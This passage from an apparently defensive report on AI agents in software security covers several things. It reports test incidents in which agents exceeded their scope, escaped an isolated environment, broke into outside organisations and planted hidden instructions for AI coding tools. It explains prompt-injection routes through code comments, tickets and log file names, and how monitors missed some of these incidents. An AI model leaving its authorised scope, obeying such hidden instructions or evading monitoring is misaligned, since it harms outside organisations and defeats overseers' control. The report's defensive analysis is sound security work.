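- Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models in one of its tests had left an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it later paused some model work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).
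- AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed in August that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off, and AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring.
- Anthropic later found a fourth breach, from January, in tests built by the same partner, and widened its search to 481 million records of its models' work.

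Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major AI lab in a month to disclose a real break-in by its models. The wider search found no other case as serious as the four.

In both the Anthropic and AISI cases, the agents were pursuing the task they had been given, which was often very hard or had become impossible. They had a live internet connection, no misuse filters and no clear limit on where they could look. Anthropic wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and did not list the systems in scope. AISI had not told its agents to leave outside people and systems alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. Some of its prompts also gave agents the false impression that no solution existed within the scope, but agents overstepped in some correctly configured runs too.

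Nobody stopped the agents in time, either. AISI's agents began acting outside their scope on 25 July, but its general security monitoring did not flag this until 28 July. AISI then ended every run within an hour. The earliest of Anthropic's first three cases dated from April, and the January case came to light only in August. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations covered by its July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

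The OpenAI case differs because its models escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal. In the Anthropic cases, the environments were left unsealed by mistake, and AISI left its environment open on purpose. Isolation can therefore fail in at least two ways, and a company needs another safeguard for when it does.

How often agents overstep depends heavily on the model and the setup. AISI found that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, although most of the out-of-scope actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In its first review, Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006. This much lower rate does not show that Anthropic's tests were safer, because the review covered runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have obtained internet access, whereas AISI had deliberately switched access on. Anthropic also missed some runs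 that turned out to have access, including the one behind the January breach.

These were tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its own cases. But partners with access to Mythos 5 also use it without those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the companies with the strongest security models have more need to set their own limits.

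### Hidden instructions in code, tickets and logs

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is examining as text, and it can mistake one for the other. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the material, which is called prompt injection. Security agents are unusually exposed to it because their work involves reading suspicious material.

Suppose an outsider contributes code to the photo program with a comment claiming that the security team has already approved the file. If the auditing agent relies on the comment, it may skip the file, and the company will see an ordinary clean scan. An outsider could also file a false bug report asking the triage agent to include private settings in its reply. Someone uploading a photograph can even put a message in the server log, because the server records the file name they choose.

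For this reason, *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), guidance from Google Cloud's security consultancy Mandiant, advises companies to treat even their own code as untrusted input. In-house code usually depends on outside libraries, and attackers can hide instructions in those too.

A misled agent can also do things that the person misleading it could not. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee does not have permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes the evidence. Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy.

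Agents may themselves write hidden instructions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in some of the 19 actions in AISI's test, agents planted hidden instructions intended to manipulate AI coding systems.

Czarniak recommends filtering with both fixed rules, which block certain actions whatever the model decides, and a second model, which looks for malicious instructions. The fixed rules protect more reliably, because the second model reads the same text and could make the same mistake. The national agencies say that checking inputs only partly reduces the risk. Neither guide reports how many hidden instructions such filters miss, so a company should plan for an agent that sometimes obeys one.

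### A route into the software supply

A change to the photo program reaches everyone who installs the next version. Someone who took over the patching agent could try to send them all a malicious change disguised as a security fix. Attackers already target developers and their tools for this reason, and an agent gives them another target.

The takeover could begin with a stolen key, a hidden instruction or one of the tools connected to the agent. Czarniak warns that a harmless plug-in can become dangerous when its maker, or someone who has broken into the maker's systems, releases an update. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and gains all the agent's powers, including approving payments. The records look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action.

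The software around the model can also have flaws. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,888 vulnerabilities associated with AI software components. It confirmed that attackers could exploit only 41 of them solely through a language model's output or decisions, but 51.2% of those were critical. In seven of the 41, the danger came from which tool the model chose or what details it passed to the tool.

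Repair agents also fixed the 41 flaws less often than they fixed conventional flaws, with first-attempt success falling by an average of 10.8%. A company therefore cannot rely on its patching agent to repair the weaknesses that make agents vulnerable. But the other flaws in the collection did not depend on a model in this way, so ordinary patching of the agent's scaffold and tools will probably remove more of them than any defence specific to AI.

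In AISI's most serious case, which directly involved the supply chain, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but the human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but it considers several of its cases close calls because people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm.

### What each safeguard limits

CISA (2026) announced the agencies' joint guidance on 1 May, before the incidents became public. Under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out much of the work discussed here, since searching private code for flaws and attacking a live network are both sensitive tasks. A company that uses agents for this work anyway has more reason to adopt the guidance's other controls.

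**Written authorisation and stop conditions.** The authorisation for a simulated attack should set network boundaries as well as the agreed targets and actions. Anthropic now tells its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that may be false. Czarniak adds that a company should get the model provider's agreement, since many providers block or slow automated attacks. Stop conditions cover situations the authorisation doesn't address. For example, the agent should stop and ask if the photo company's test server goes offline or if it reaches a machine it can't identify. Limits on time and attempts also keep it from working indefinitely on a flaw it can't prove. These measures limit honest mistakes, but a hijacked agent may ignore them.

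**Isolated test environments.** The agent works inside a container, a closed-off environment on a computer, without administrator rights. The test uses invented photographs and accounts instead of customers' data. If the agent runs a destructive command, it damages only the copy. Anthropic asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses in it under close supervision. They must also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for one outside the test environment. A test of the live network can't have this protection, so the other limits matter more there.

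**Lists of permitted destinations.** The container can connect only to addresses on a list, such as the model provider, the repository and the test server. This is safer than a list of forbidden addresses, which would have to include every address the agent should not reach. But an approved site can still allow actions the agent should not take. Some of the actions in AISI's test took place on GitHub, which many coding agents need for legitimate work. A company may therefore also have to limit what the agent can do on approved sites.

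**A separate identity for each agent.** Both guides recommend giving every agent its own identity, and the agencies want each one to have its own cryptographic keys. Czarniak would link each identity to a human controller. The agencies also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. If the patching agent misbehaves, the photo company can then disable it without stopping the auditor, and can contact the person who controls it. These measures limit confusion and impersonation, but a hijacked agent still has a valid identity.

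**Short-lived access to one repository.** Czarniak recommends keys that work briefly and only for the repository and branch (a separate line of changes) under review. If the company has 200 repositories, a stolen permanent key to all of them exposes every one until someone notices the theft. A half-hour key to the photo program limits the exposure to one repository for at most half an hour. This helps less if the attacker controls the agent itself, because the agent will receive a new key with its next task. The agencies add that systems should check permission at every request, because an approval given when the agent started may no longer be valid.

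**Separating read and write access.** The agencies suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. The photo company's auditor would read untrusted code but be unable to change anything, and the patching agent would receive only the auditor's finding. An instruction hidden in the code could still reach the patching agent through the finding, so the auditor should pass on fixed items, such as a file name and a line number, with as little free text as possible. Czarniak also restricts agents in the release pipeline to proposing changes, so a person decides whether to merge them.

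The agencies recommend running agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. For each fix an agent writes, Czarniak would record the model version, the test results and the engineer who approved it. Such logs preserve evidence, but they prevent harm only if a person or monitoring program reads them in time. That is difficult because, as the agencies note, agents produce very long and repetitive logs.

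### Measured effects and untested advice

The best measurements come from Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. Researchers reran the model from points in the record of that incident after changing the input. The table shows how often the model then acted against the company's system.

| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Went further | Total |
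|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's instruction prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the target was real made almost no difference, because the model had already identified it as real and treated it as part of the exercise. A clear prohibition from the operator stopped the behavior completely. This is good evidence for putting an agent's scope in writing, which takes almost no effort.

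This doesn't show that a prohibition always works. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns of each version, and zero cases in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. All the reruns also came from one incident with one model. In a different incident, Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers gave it unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet.

Researchers also tested the effect of telling an internal Anthropic model that it could end its task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they reran the model from the moment its target went offline, it ended the task within four turns every time. When they reran it from a later point, where it was already debating whether its surroundings were real, it ended the task within ten turns in 40% of reruns. The option therefore seems to work best early on. It also has to be configured correctly. In the January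 incident, the model tried to abandon its task, but a configuration error prevented it, and it tried seven more times before the run ended.

The evidence for monitoring is more limited. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. It says that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, and that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three attacks, while another set would have blocked two. A monitor that reviews the model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic produced these results itself, on cases it already knew about, and its summary doesn't give a false alarm rate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

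Better training may make agents less likely to exceed their authority, but it has not eliminated the problem. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic questions how well these rates carry over to real systems, because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

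Neither guide gives comparable measurements to support the advice on identities, short-lived keys, separate roles and protected logs. The agencies say that methods for evaluating agents' security are immature and can give different results after small changes in wording. Still, some of these controls need less experimental support than an instruction does. A key that opens only one repository, if configured correctly, keeps the agent out of the others even when the model misinterprets its instructions.

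That is the condition that failed in Anthropic's tests, and a company can check it directly. Before each deployment, the photo company can try to access a second repository with the agent's key, connect to an unlisted address from the container, and delete a log entry. All three attempts should fail. The company can also plant a harmless hidden instruction in a test copy of the code and measure how often the agent follows it, since the published guidance gives no rate.

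## How the analyst's work changes

A person must decide what security agents may access or change, judge their work and investigate when one exceeds its limits. At the photo company, the analyst does this, having previously done most of the agents' work by hand.

### A working day before and after

Before security agents were in use, the analyst might have spent the morning reading the code that handles photo captions and creating a photo file that crashed the program. In the afternoon, the analyst might have drafted a fix and run a routine check that the upload servers still blocked known attacks.

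An analyst who works with agents starts the day with their results. Overnight, the agents have reported nine flaws, reproduced six and written fixes for five. The analyst settles a disagreement with the developers over whether one finding is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and sends back a fix that changes how logins work. The analyst then decides which servers the next simulated attack may touch, and spends the rest of the afternoon finding out why the auditing agent skipped a folder.

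This day is invented, and some parts of it have much better evidence than others:

| Task | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First reading of code | Moves to agents | Vendors' reports, such as OpenAI's |
| Reproducing flaws | Moves to agents | Vendors' reports; observed at curl, where many reports now include a demonstration |
| Drafting fixes | Moves in part | Vendors' reports; curl's maintainers still usually work out the fix themselves |
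| Routine attack tests | Moves to agents | Observed in trials; regular use in place of people is mostly a forecast |
| Collecting evidence on alerts | Moves to agents | Observed at one university |
| Reviewing code changes | Grows | Observed at one software company |
| Judging disputed findings | Grows | Observed at curl |
| Setting scope and priorities | Grows | Forecast |
| Investigating agents' failures | Grows | Observed at AI developers; a forecast for other companies |

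### What analysts hand over and what they keep

The closest look at this change is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which describes 14 months in a large university's security operations centre, the team that watches the network and investigates alerts. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an agent that looked up the evidence on an alert and drafted the report. The agent could read the centre's systems but not change them. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 tickets, the records of individual alerts.

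The analysts reused at least part of the agent's text on 91% of the tickets, but accepted its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. They mostly kept a draft almost whole or wrote their own. When they rejected a recommendation, they usually kept the evidence and deleted the last few sentences.

Local knowledge explains many of the disagreements. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a service that lets outsiders reach a private computer. That looks suspicious in an office, but students at this university often set up such connections on their own devices, and the agent had no tool for finding this out.

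Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time per ticket. The saving is uncertain because they compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. The analysts often removed an action the agent had proposed but never added one, so all 38 alerts that the agent called harmless closed without action. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the study could have missed a real attack among those alerts.

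Other analysts have also used AI for help while keeping decisions for themselves. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a ten-month study by Singh and colleagues in which 45 analysts used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands, scripts and logs. Understanding commands accounted for 31% of their 3,090 queries, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research.

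*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They used to worry mainly about false alarms, but as they delegate more, they worry about missing attacks because people rely too much on the model. They were still willing to adopt the models, partly because they felt competition left them little choice.

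### What happens when an agent dismisses an alert

Some evidence supports that worry. Lbath and colleagues warn that automated triage missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts in one scenario. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) reported that figure in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and had agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or pass it to an analyst.

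Tsegai and colleagues compared five ways of organising the investigation, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest, which made a few searches and then decided, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The others missed more, up to 70.2%, although some used several times as much computation.

A common mistake was to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. The agent that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but only 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own decision introduced more errors than it fixed. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

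Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. With the same model, the share of missed attack alerts fell to 3.1%, so the way the work is organised can matter a great deal. But they designed it after studying the mistakes the other five systems had made on the same alerts, which probably makes the result look better than it should.

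Neither figure shows how well today's agents would protect a company. All but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and the model was well over a year old. Attacks also made up 18% of the test alerts, an unusually high share. The improved system wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, a centre with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real attacks, would send analysts nearly 120 false alarms along with the ten or so real ones.

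Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor that reports 80% precision for a detection system over 120 days of real use, but precision does not measure how many attacks the system missed.

### When agents produce more than people can review

Software development has a longer record of what happens when output grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging). The data covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

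Among the 564 developers with enough activity to analyse, monthly pull requests per person rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of this rise may have had causes other than AI, and the main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by about 1.5. The added changes were larger, and more of them were features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

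Total volume rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The company relied more on automatic reviewers to keep up:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes before, there were now about 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People carefully reviewed more changes than before, but these made up a much smaller share of the code.

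The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. The share of changes merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues also consider essentially flat. They see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The study covered ordinary software work at one company that was unusually keen on AI, so results may differ for security teams.

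Data from other projects partly agree. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Two-thirds of these changes came from people who did not own the code, although one would expect maintainers to check such contributors' work most carefully.

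Reviewers do not always approve AI-written code without question. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments from human reviewers than comparable changes did, and took about 20% longer to merge once review began. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on the work of four out of five agents, but faster merging, perhaps because people gave the agents smaller and clearer tasks.

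Maintainers also have to make real decisions about security patches. They merged 69% of those from Patch the Planet, according to Lbath and colleagues.

### Why it is hard to supervise a system that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch a machine that seldom fails and take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge noted that when little is happening, even highly motivated people can keep watching for only about half an hour.

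People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are actively looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading a patch is a different task, but the reviewer faces the same temptation to stop looking early. If one fix in 200 is harmful and a reviewer reads 20 a day, a harmful one turns up about once every two working weeks.

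Reviewing a machine's output adds another difficulty, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

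Security agents could lead an analyst to skip a file because the agent reported nothing there, or to approve a patch because the agent's explanation sounds right. Telling analysts to be careful does little to prevent this if their workload leaves them a few minutes per patch.

Skills also fade when people stop using them. Some evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports that after clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, experienced doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so other changes could explain part of the drop.

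Analysts can reasonably let some skills fade, such as looking up network addresses or formatting reports. Few programmers can write machine code, and software is no worse for it. That argument is much weaker for tracing a flaw to its cause, because analysts need that skill to notice when an agent's patch only hides the crash.

### How juniors will learn

New analysts have usually learned by closing routine alerts and reproducing simple bugs, the work that agents take over first. Bainbridge also foresaw this problem in automated plants, where the first supervisors had once run the plant by hand but later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

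The university centre employs students, partly to train them. Its managers gave the agent only to analysts with at least six months of experience, because beginners might miss its mistakes. If the agent later handles every routine alert, beginners will need another way to gain that experience.

Perhaps AI can teach beginners. They can ask what an unfamiliar command does and get an answer at once, as many of the analysts in the study by Singh and colleagues did. AI tools may also bring new people into the field, since first-time finders earned most of the credits in public vulnerability records in 2026. But someone who gets an answer or finds a flaw with an agent may not be able to judge the result alone. In research cited by He and colleagues, the ability to check AI-written code remained concentrated among experienced developers, and access to AI widened the gap.

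Others would move beginners straight to reviewing agents' work, but a reviewer who has never fixed a flaw may not know what a bad fix looks like. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, AI raised the output of junior and senior engineers by similar proportions, so juniors can be productive with it, but output is a poor measure of learning.

Practice on past cases is more promising. The replayed attack that Tsegai and colleagues built for testing agents would also suit trainees, who could search real records and compare their verdicts with the known answers. A company could do the same with its old vulnerabilities by giving trainees the code from before the fix. Bainbridge recommended simulators for much the same reason, along with regular periods of manual work. At the photo company, each analyst might investigate a few alerts a week without the agent and compare the results afterwards.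 This takes time that the agent was supposed to save, so managers would have to keep setting it aside when the queue grows.

### Making review more effective

An analyst can check a claim much faster if the evidence comes with it. At the university centre, analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks. Its reports contained search results as text, which a model can invent, and one analyst repeated every search by hand. Banstola and colleagues then had the software attach screenshots of the original pages. Over the next nine weeks, analysts used it on 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them.

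An agent can draw a wrong conclusion from genuine evidence. In one case, an alert's documentation linked to a known piece of malware, and the agent wrote as if that malware were on the computer in question. A page about the malware shows that it is dangerous but not that it was on that computer. A patch report should therefore connect each claim to its evidence. For the photo program, it would show the line where the false length enters and a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards.

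Reviewers can also reach their own verdict before they see the agent's. This takes longer, but it prevents the agent's explanation from influencing them. Tsegai and colleagues' system applies a similar idea to agents, since the challenger never sees the first agent's reasoning. In their test, the final judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones. It is not yet clear whether people would benefit as much from this.

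Matching review to risk lets reviewers spend more time on the changes that could do the most harm. The photo company might accept a corrected error message after automatic checks, but require a specialist to approve changes to logins, permissions or payments. Suppose reviewers have 2,500 hours a year for 10,000 fixes, of which 50 are harmful. The catch rates below are invented.

| Use of the 2,500 hours | Catch rate among reviewed fixes | Harmful fixes that get through |
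|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes on every fix | 40% | 30 |
| 2.5 hours on the riskiest 1,000, which include 40 harmful fixes | 90% | 14 |
| 2.5 hours on the riskiest 1,000, which include 20 harmful fixes | 90% | 32 |

Sorting fixes by risk halves the damage if the company sorts them well, but leads to slightly more damage than treating every fix alike if most of the harmful fixes end up in the group that nobody reads.

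Random deep audits can reveal that kind of mistake. A specialist picks some approved fixes at random, including low-risk ones, and reviews each from scratch. If 7% of fixes are incomplete, an audit of 300 should find about 21 of them. Audits are much less useful for finding very rare harm. If 15 harmful fixes are hidden among 10,000, an audit of 300 will miss all of them nearly two-thirds of the time.

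### Measuring reviewers with planted faults

A company can find out what its reviewers miss by planting faults, as it can with agents. Someone outside the review team puts bad fixes into the queue and records which ones the reviewers catch. The company must keep these fixes out of the released software, for example by having the release system block them even if reviewers approve them.

Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted faults. Their catch rate is 70%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82% (a 95% confidence interval). If 50 of the 10,000 fixes they review each year are harmful, they will miss about 15, though the uncertainty in the catch rate means the number could be anywhere from 9 to 23.

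Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side takes roughly 320 faults, which would make bad fixes seven times as common as before, at about 3.6% of the queue. Reviewers who see bad fixes that often will probably look harder, as the volunteers did when targets were common, and the test will overstate how well they do in normal conditions. The company can reduce this problem by using fewer faults at a time over a longer period and combining the results.

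The faults also have to resemble real ones. Patches that passed every automatic check before an expert rejected them are a good source. An overall rate can hide a weakness against one kind of fault. If the 40 faults were split evenly between patches that left a crash in place and patches that quietly changed who could log in, reviewers might catch 18 of the first kind but only 10 of the second. They would miss 30% overall, but if most of the harmful fixes in the real queue affect logins, about half would get through.

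Repeating the test shows whether a change in the review process has worked. If reviewers caught 28 of 40 faults the first time and catch 36 of 40 similar faults after the company starts attaching evidence to every patch, the improvement is probably real, because chance would seldom produce so large a difference. A rise to only 32 could easily be luck.

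## How much to delegate: evidence, thresholds and accountability

Once the photo company has measured how many bad fixes its reviewers catch, it can decide which fixes still need a reviewer. The decision depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much damage a mistake does and whether the company can undo it.

### A ladder of delegation

The company can widen an agent's freedom in steps. The steps below describe what a company permits, not what a system can do, which is what the autonomy levels of Lbath and colleagues describe. For example, a company may limit an agent to suggesting fixes even if the agent could patch flaws on its own.

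| What the agent may do | Consequence of a mistake | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | People waste time on a false report | Most findings in a reviewed sample are correct |
| Draft a change | Reviewers waste time on a bad patch | Experts accept most drafts for that type of flaw |
| Merge after approval | A bad patch that the reviewer missed enters the code | The reviewers' catch rate on planted faults |
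| Merge alone, with rollback ready | A bad patch stays in use until someone notices | A failure rate below a set limit, and a rehearsed rollback |
| Choose its own targets | The agent may harm systems that nobody meant to include | Barriers that hold under test, and long runs without a breach of scope |

Modest evidence is enough to let an agent write suggestions and drafts, because they change nothing until a person acts on them. The main danger is that the company stops looking for flaws in other ways, even though a sample of correct findings doesn't show what the agent missed. Once the agent merges approved changes, the company also needs evidence about its reviewers. The company's software must also ensure that the agent merges exactly the version the reviewer approved.

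Letting the agent merge changes on its own is the largest step, because nobody reviews them before they take effect. The company should rehearse a rollback by releasing a harmless fault and timing how long it takes to remove. The agent must also have no control over the tests it has to pass. GitLab sets such checks centrally, so neither a person nor an agent can waive them for their own changes.

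The risk of letting an agent choose its own targets depends on which systems it can choose from. An auditing agent that decides which of the company's own repositories to search next risks little more than wasted computing. An attack agent that picks systems on a live network could enter another organisation's computers, which no rollback can undo. In AISI's tests, with misuse filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol left its scope in 1 of 35 runs, a result compatible with a true rate of up to 13%. People should therefore control the list of permitted systems, with technical barriers to enforce it.

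The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend grading each action by its likely impact and how easy it is to reverse. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. But agents built on the same model may share a blind spot, so their agreement can add little assurance.

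### Setting a limit on failures

No single failure rate suits every change. Let *R* be the cost of reviewing a change, *f* the share of changes that are harmful, *k* the share of harmful changes that a reviewer would catch, and *L* the loss from one harmful change. Skipping the review saves money if:

f < R / (k·L)

If a review costs $70 and reviewers catch 70% of harmful changes, the limit is $100 divided by the loss. The losses in the table are invented.

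| Change | Loss if harmful | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of an error message | $2,000 | 5% |
| Length check in the caption code | $20,000 | 0.5% |
| How customers log in | $2 million | 0.005% |

Quick rollback raises the limit on acceptable failures by reducing the loss from each one. If monitoring and rollback cut the cost of a bad length check from $20,000 to $2,000, the company can accept ten times as many failures. Rollback helps much less with a login error, because it cannot recover customer data that someone has already copied.

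### How many clean fixes are enough

If the agent has made *n* changes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n, provided the bound is small. The bound is the failure rate *f* at which the chance of *n* clean changes, (1 − f)ⁿ, falls to 5%. After 600 clean fixes, it is about 0.5%. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n, so the company then needs about 950 fixes in total to get the same 0.5% bound.

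| Failure rate to rule out | Fixes needed with no failure | Fixes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.005% | 60,000 | 95,000 |

At 60 fixes a week, the company could test its agent on error messages in one week and on length checks in ten weeks. The company will never collect 60,000 expert-reviewed login changes, so it has to keep approving login changes itself, however good the agent seems.

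Good agents will often fail such a trial. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.25%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 600 fixes without a failure. The company may then be tempted to extend the trial to 950 fixes after one failure and to 1,260 after two, but this raises the chance that an agent exactly at the 0.5% limit passes from 5% to about 9%. The company should therefore fix the length of the trial and the permitted number of failures in advance.

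The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the experts who check the 600 fixes catch only 70% of the bad ones, a clean record rules out only failure rates above about 0.7%, and the trial needs about 860 fixes to rule out rates above 0.5%. Rollbacks miss most incomplete fixes. Even if they caught every bad fix, OpenAI's rollback rate of 0.53% would have an upper bound of 2.5% if it means one rollback in 187 fixes, or 0.9% if it means ten in about 1,900.

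### When a record stops counting

A track record applies only to one combination of model, scaffold, codebase and type of flaw. A new model may fix more flaws overall but fail to fix some that the old one fixed. Czarniak advises companies to pin the model to a frozen version, so that the provider can't change it unannounced, and to keep a set of tests for when the provider withdraws that version. The photo company could run the new model on its own past flaws, preferably ones it never published, since published fixes may be in the model's training data.

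This is hard on small companies. One that fixes ten flaws a week needs more than a year to collect 600 fixes, and by then it will probably have changed models.

A new codebase may have unwritten rules like those that misled agents in Wireshark. Some types of flaw are also much easier to see than others. Czarniak contrasts memory errors, which a crash can confirm, with flaws that depend on what the business intended, such as who may view a record. An agent testing for a flaw that depends on intent may crash an unrelated process and report success.

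The company should therefore keep a separate count for each type of change. If 560 of its 600 clean fixes added length checks and 40 changed login code, the upper bound for login changes is about 7%. Near copies also provide less evidence than independent fixes. If the 600 fixes were 30 versions of each of 20 repairs, and each repair works or fails as a whole, the company has only 20 independent trials and the bound is about 14%.

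Rare, severe failures need their own tests. Suppose one fix in 5,000 lets anyone log in as an administrator. A trial of 600 fixes would contain no such failure 89% of the time, and ruling out that rate would take about 15,000 fixes without such a failure. A specialist could instead test the agent on 200 flaws for which the obvious repair is dangerous. If the agent makes the dangerous repair in one case out of 50, this test has a 98% chance of revealing it. The company can use the result to decide which changes to keep away from the agent, but not to estimate the failure rate in ordinary work. Hidden instructions also need their own tests, because an agent may not encounter any during a trial.

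After giving the agent more freedom, the company should keep auditing a random sample of its fixes and decide in advance when to withdraw a permission. It could, for example, withdraw a permission after four failures in 200 audited fixes. Under that rule, an agent with a failure rate at the 0.5% limit would lose the permission about 2% of the time, and one whose rate had risen to 3% would lose it about 85% of the time. The company should also withdraw the permission after a single severe failure.

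### How strong the existing evidence is

No published record for patching meets these standards. Outside confirmation is strong for discovery but scarce for patch validation. To test how much this matters, Lbath and colleagues removed every result that lacked both checkable details and outside confirmation. The date when agents first discovered flaws unaided moved only from June to August 2025. The date for patch validation moved from October 2025 to September 2026, and publicly available systems no longer qualified.

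They also graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences. A strong grade requires a measured gain in security at scale, confirmed by a second organisation or several years of data. A moderate grade requires a measured result on real software. Neither grade can rest on a vendor's claims alone. All other evidence is graded weak. Only memory-safe languages earned a strong grade. The table shows eight of the 15 defences.

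| Defence | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | The falling share of memory errors in Android |
| Model-written patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers merged all of one agent's submitted kernel backports and 69% of one programme's patches |
| Automatic updates of outside components | Moderate | Projects accepted 65% of them, and 3% broke the build |
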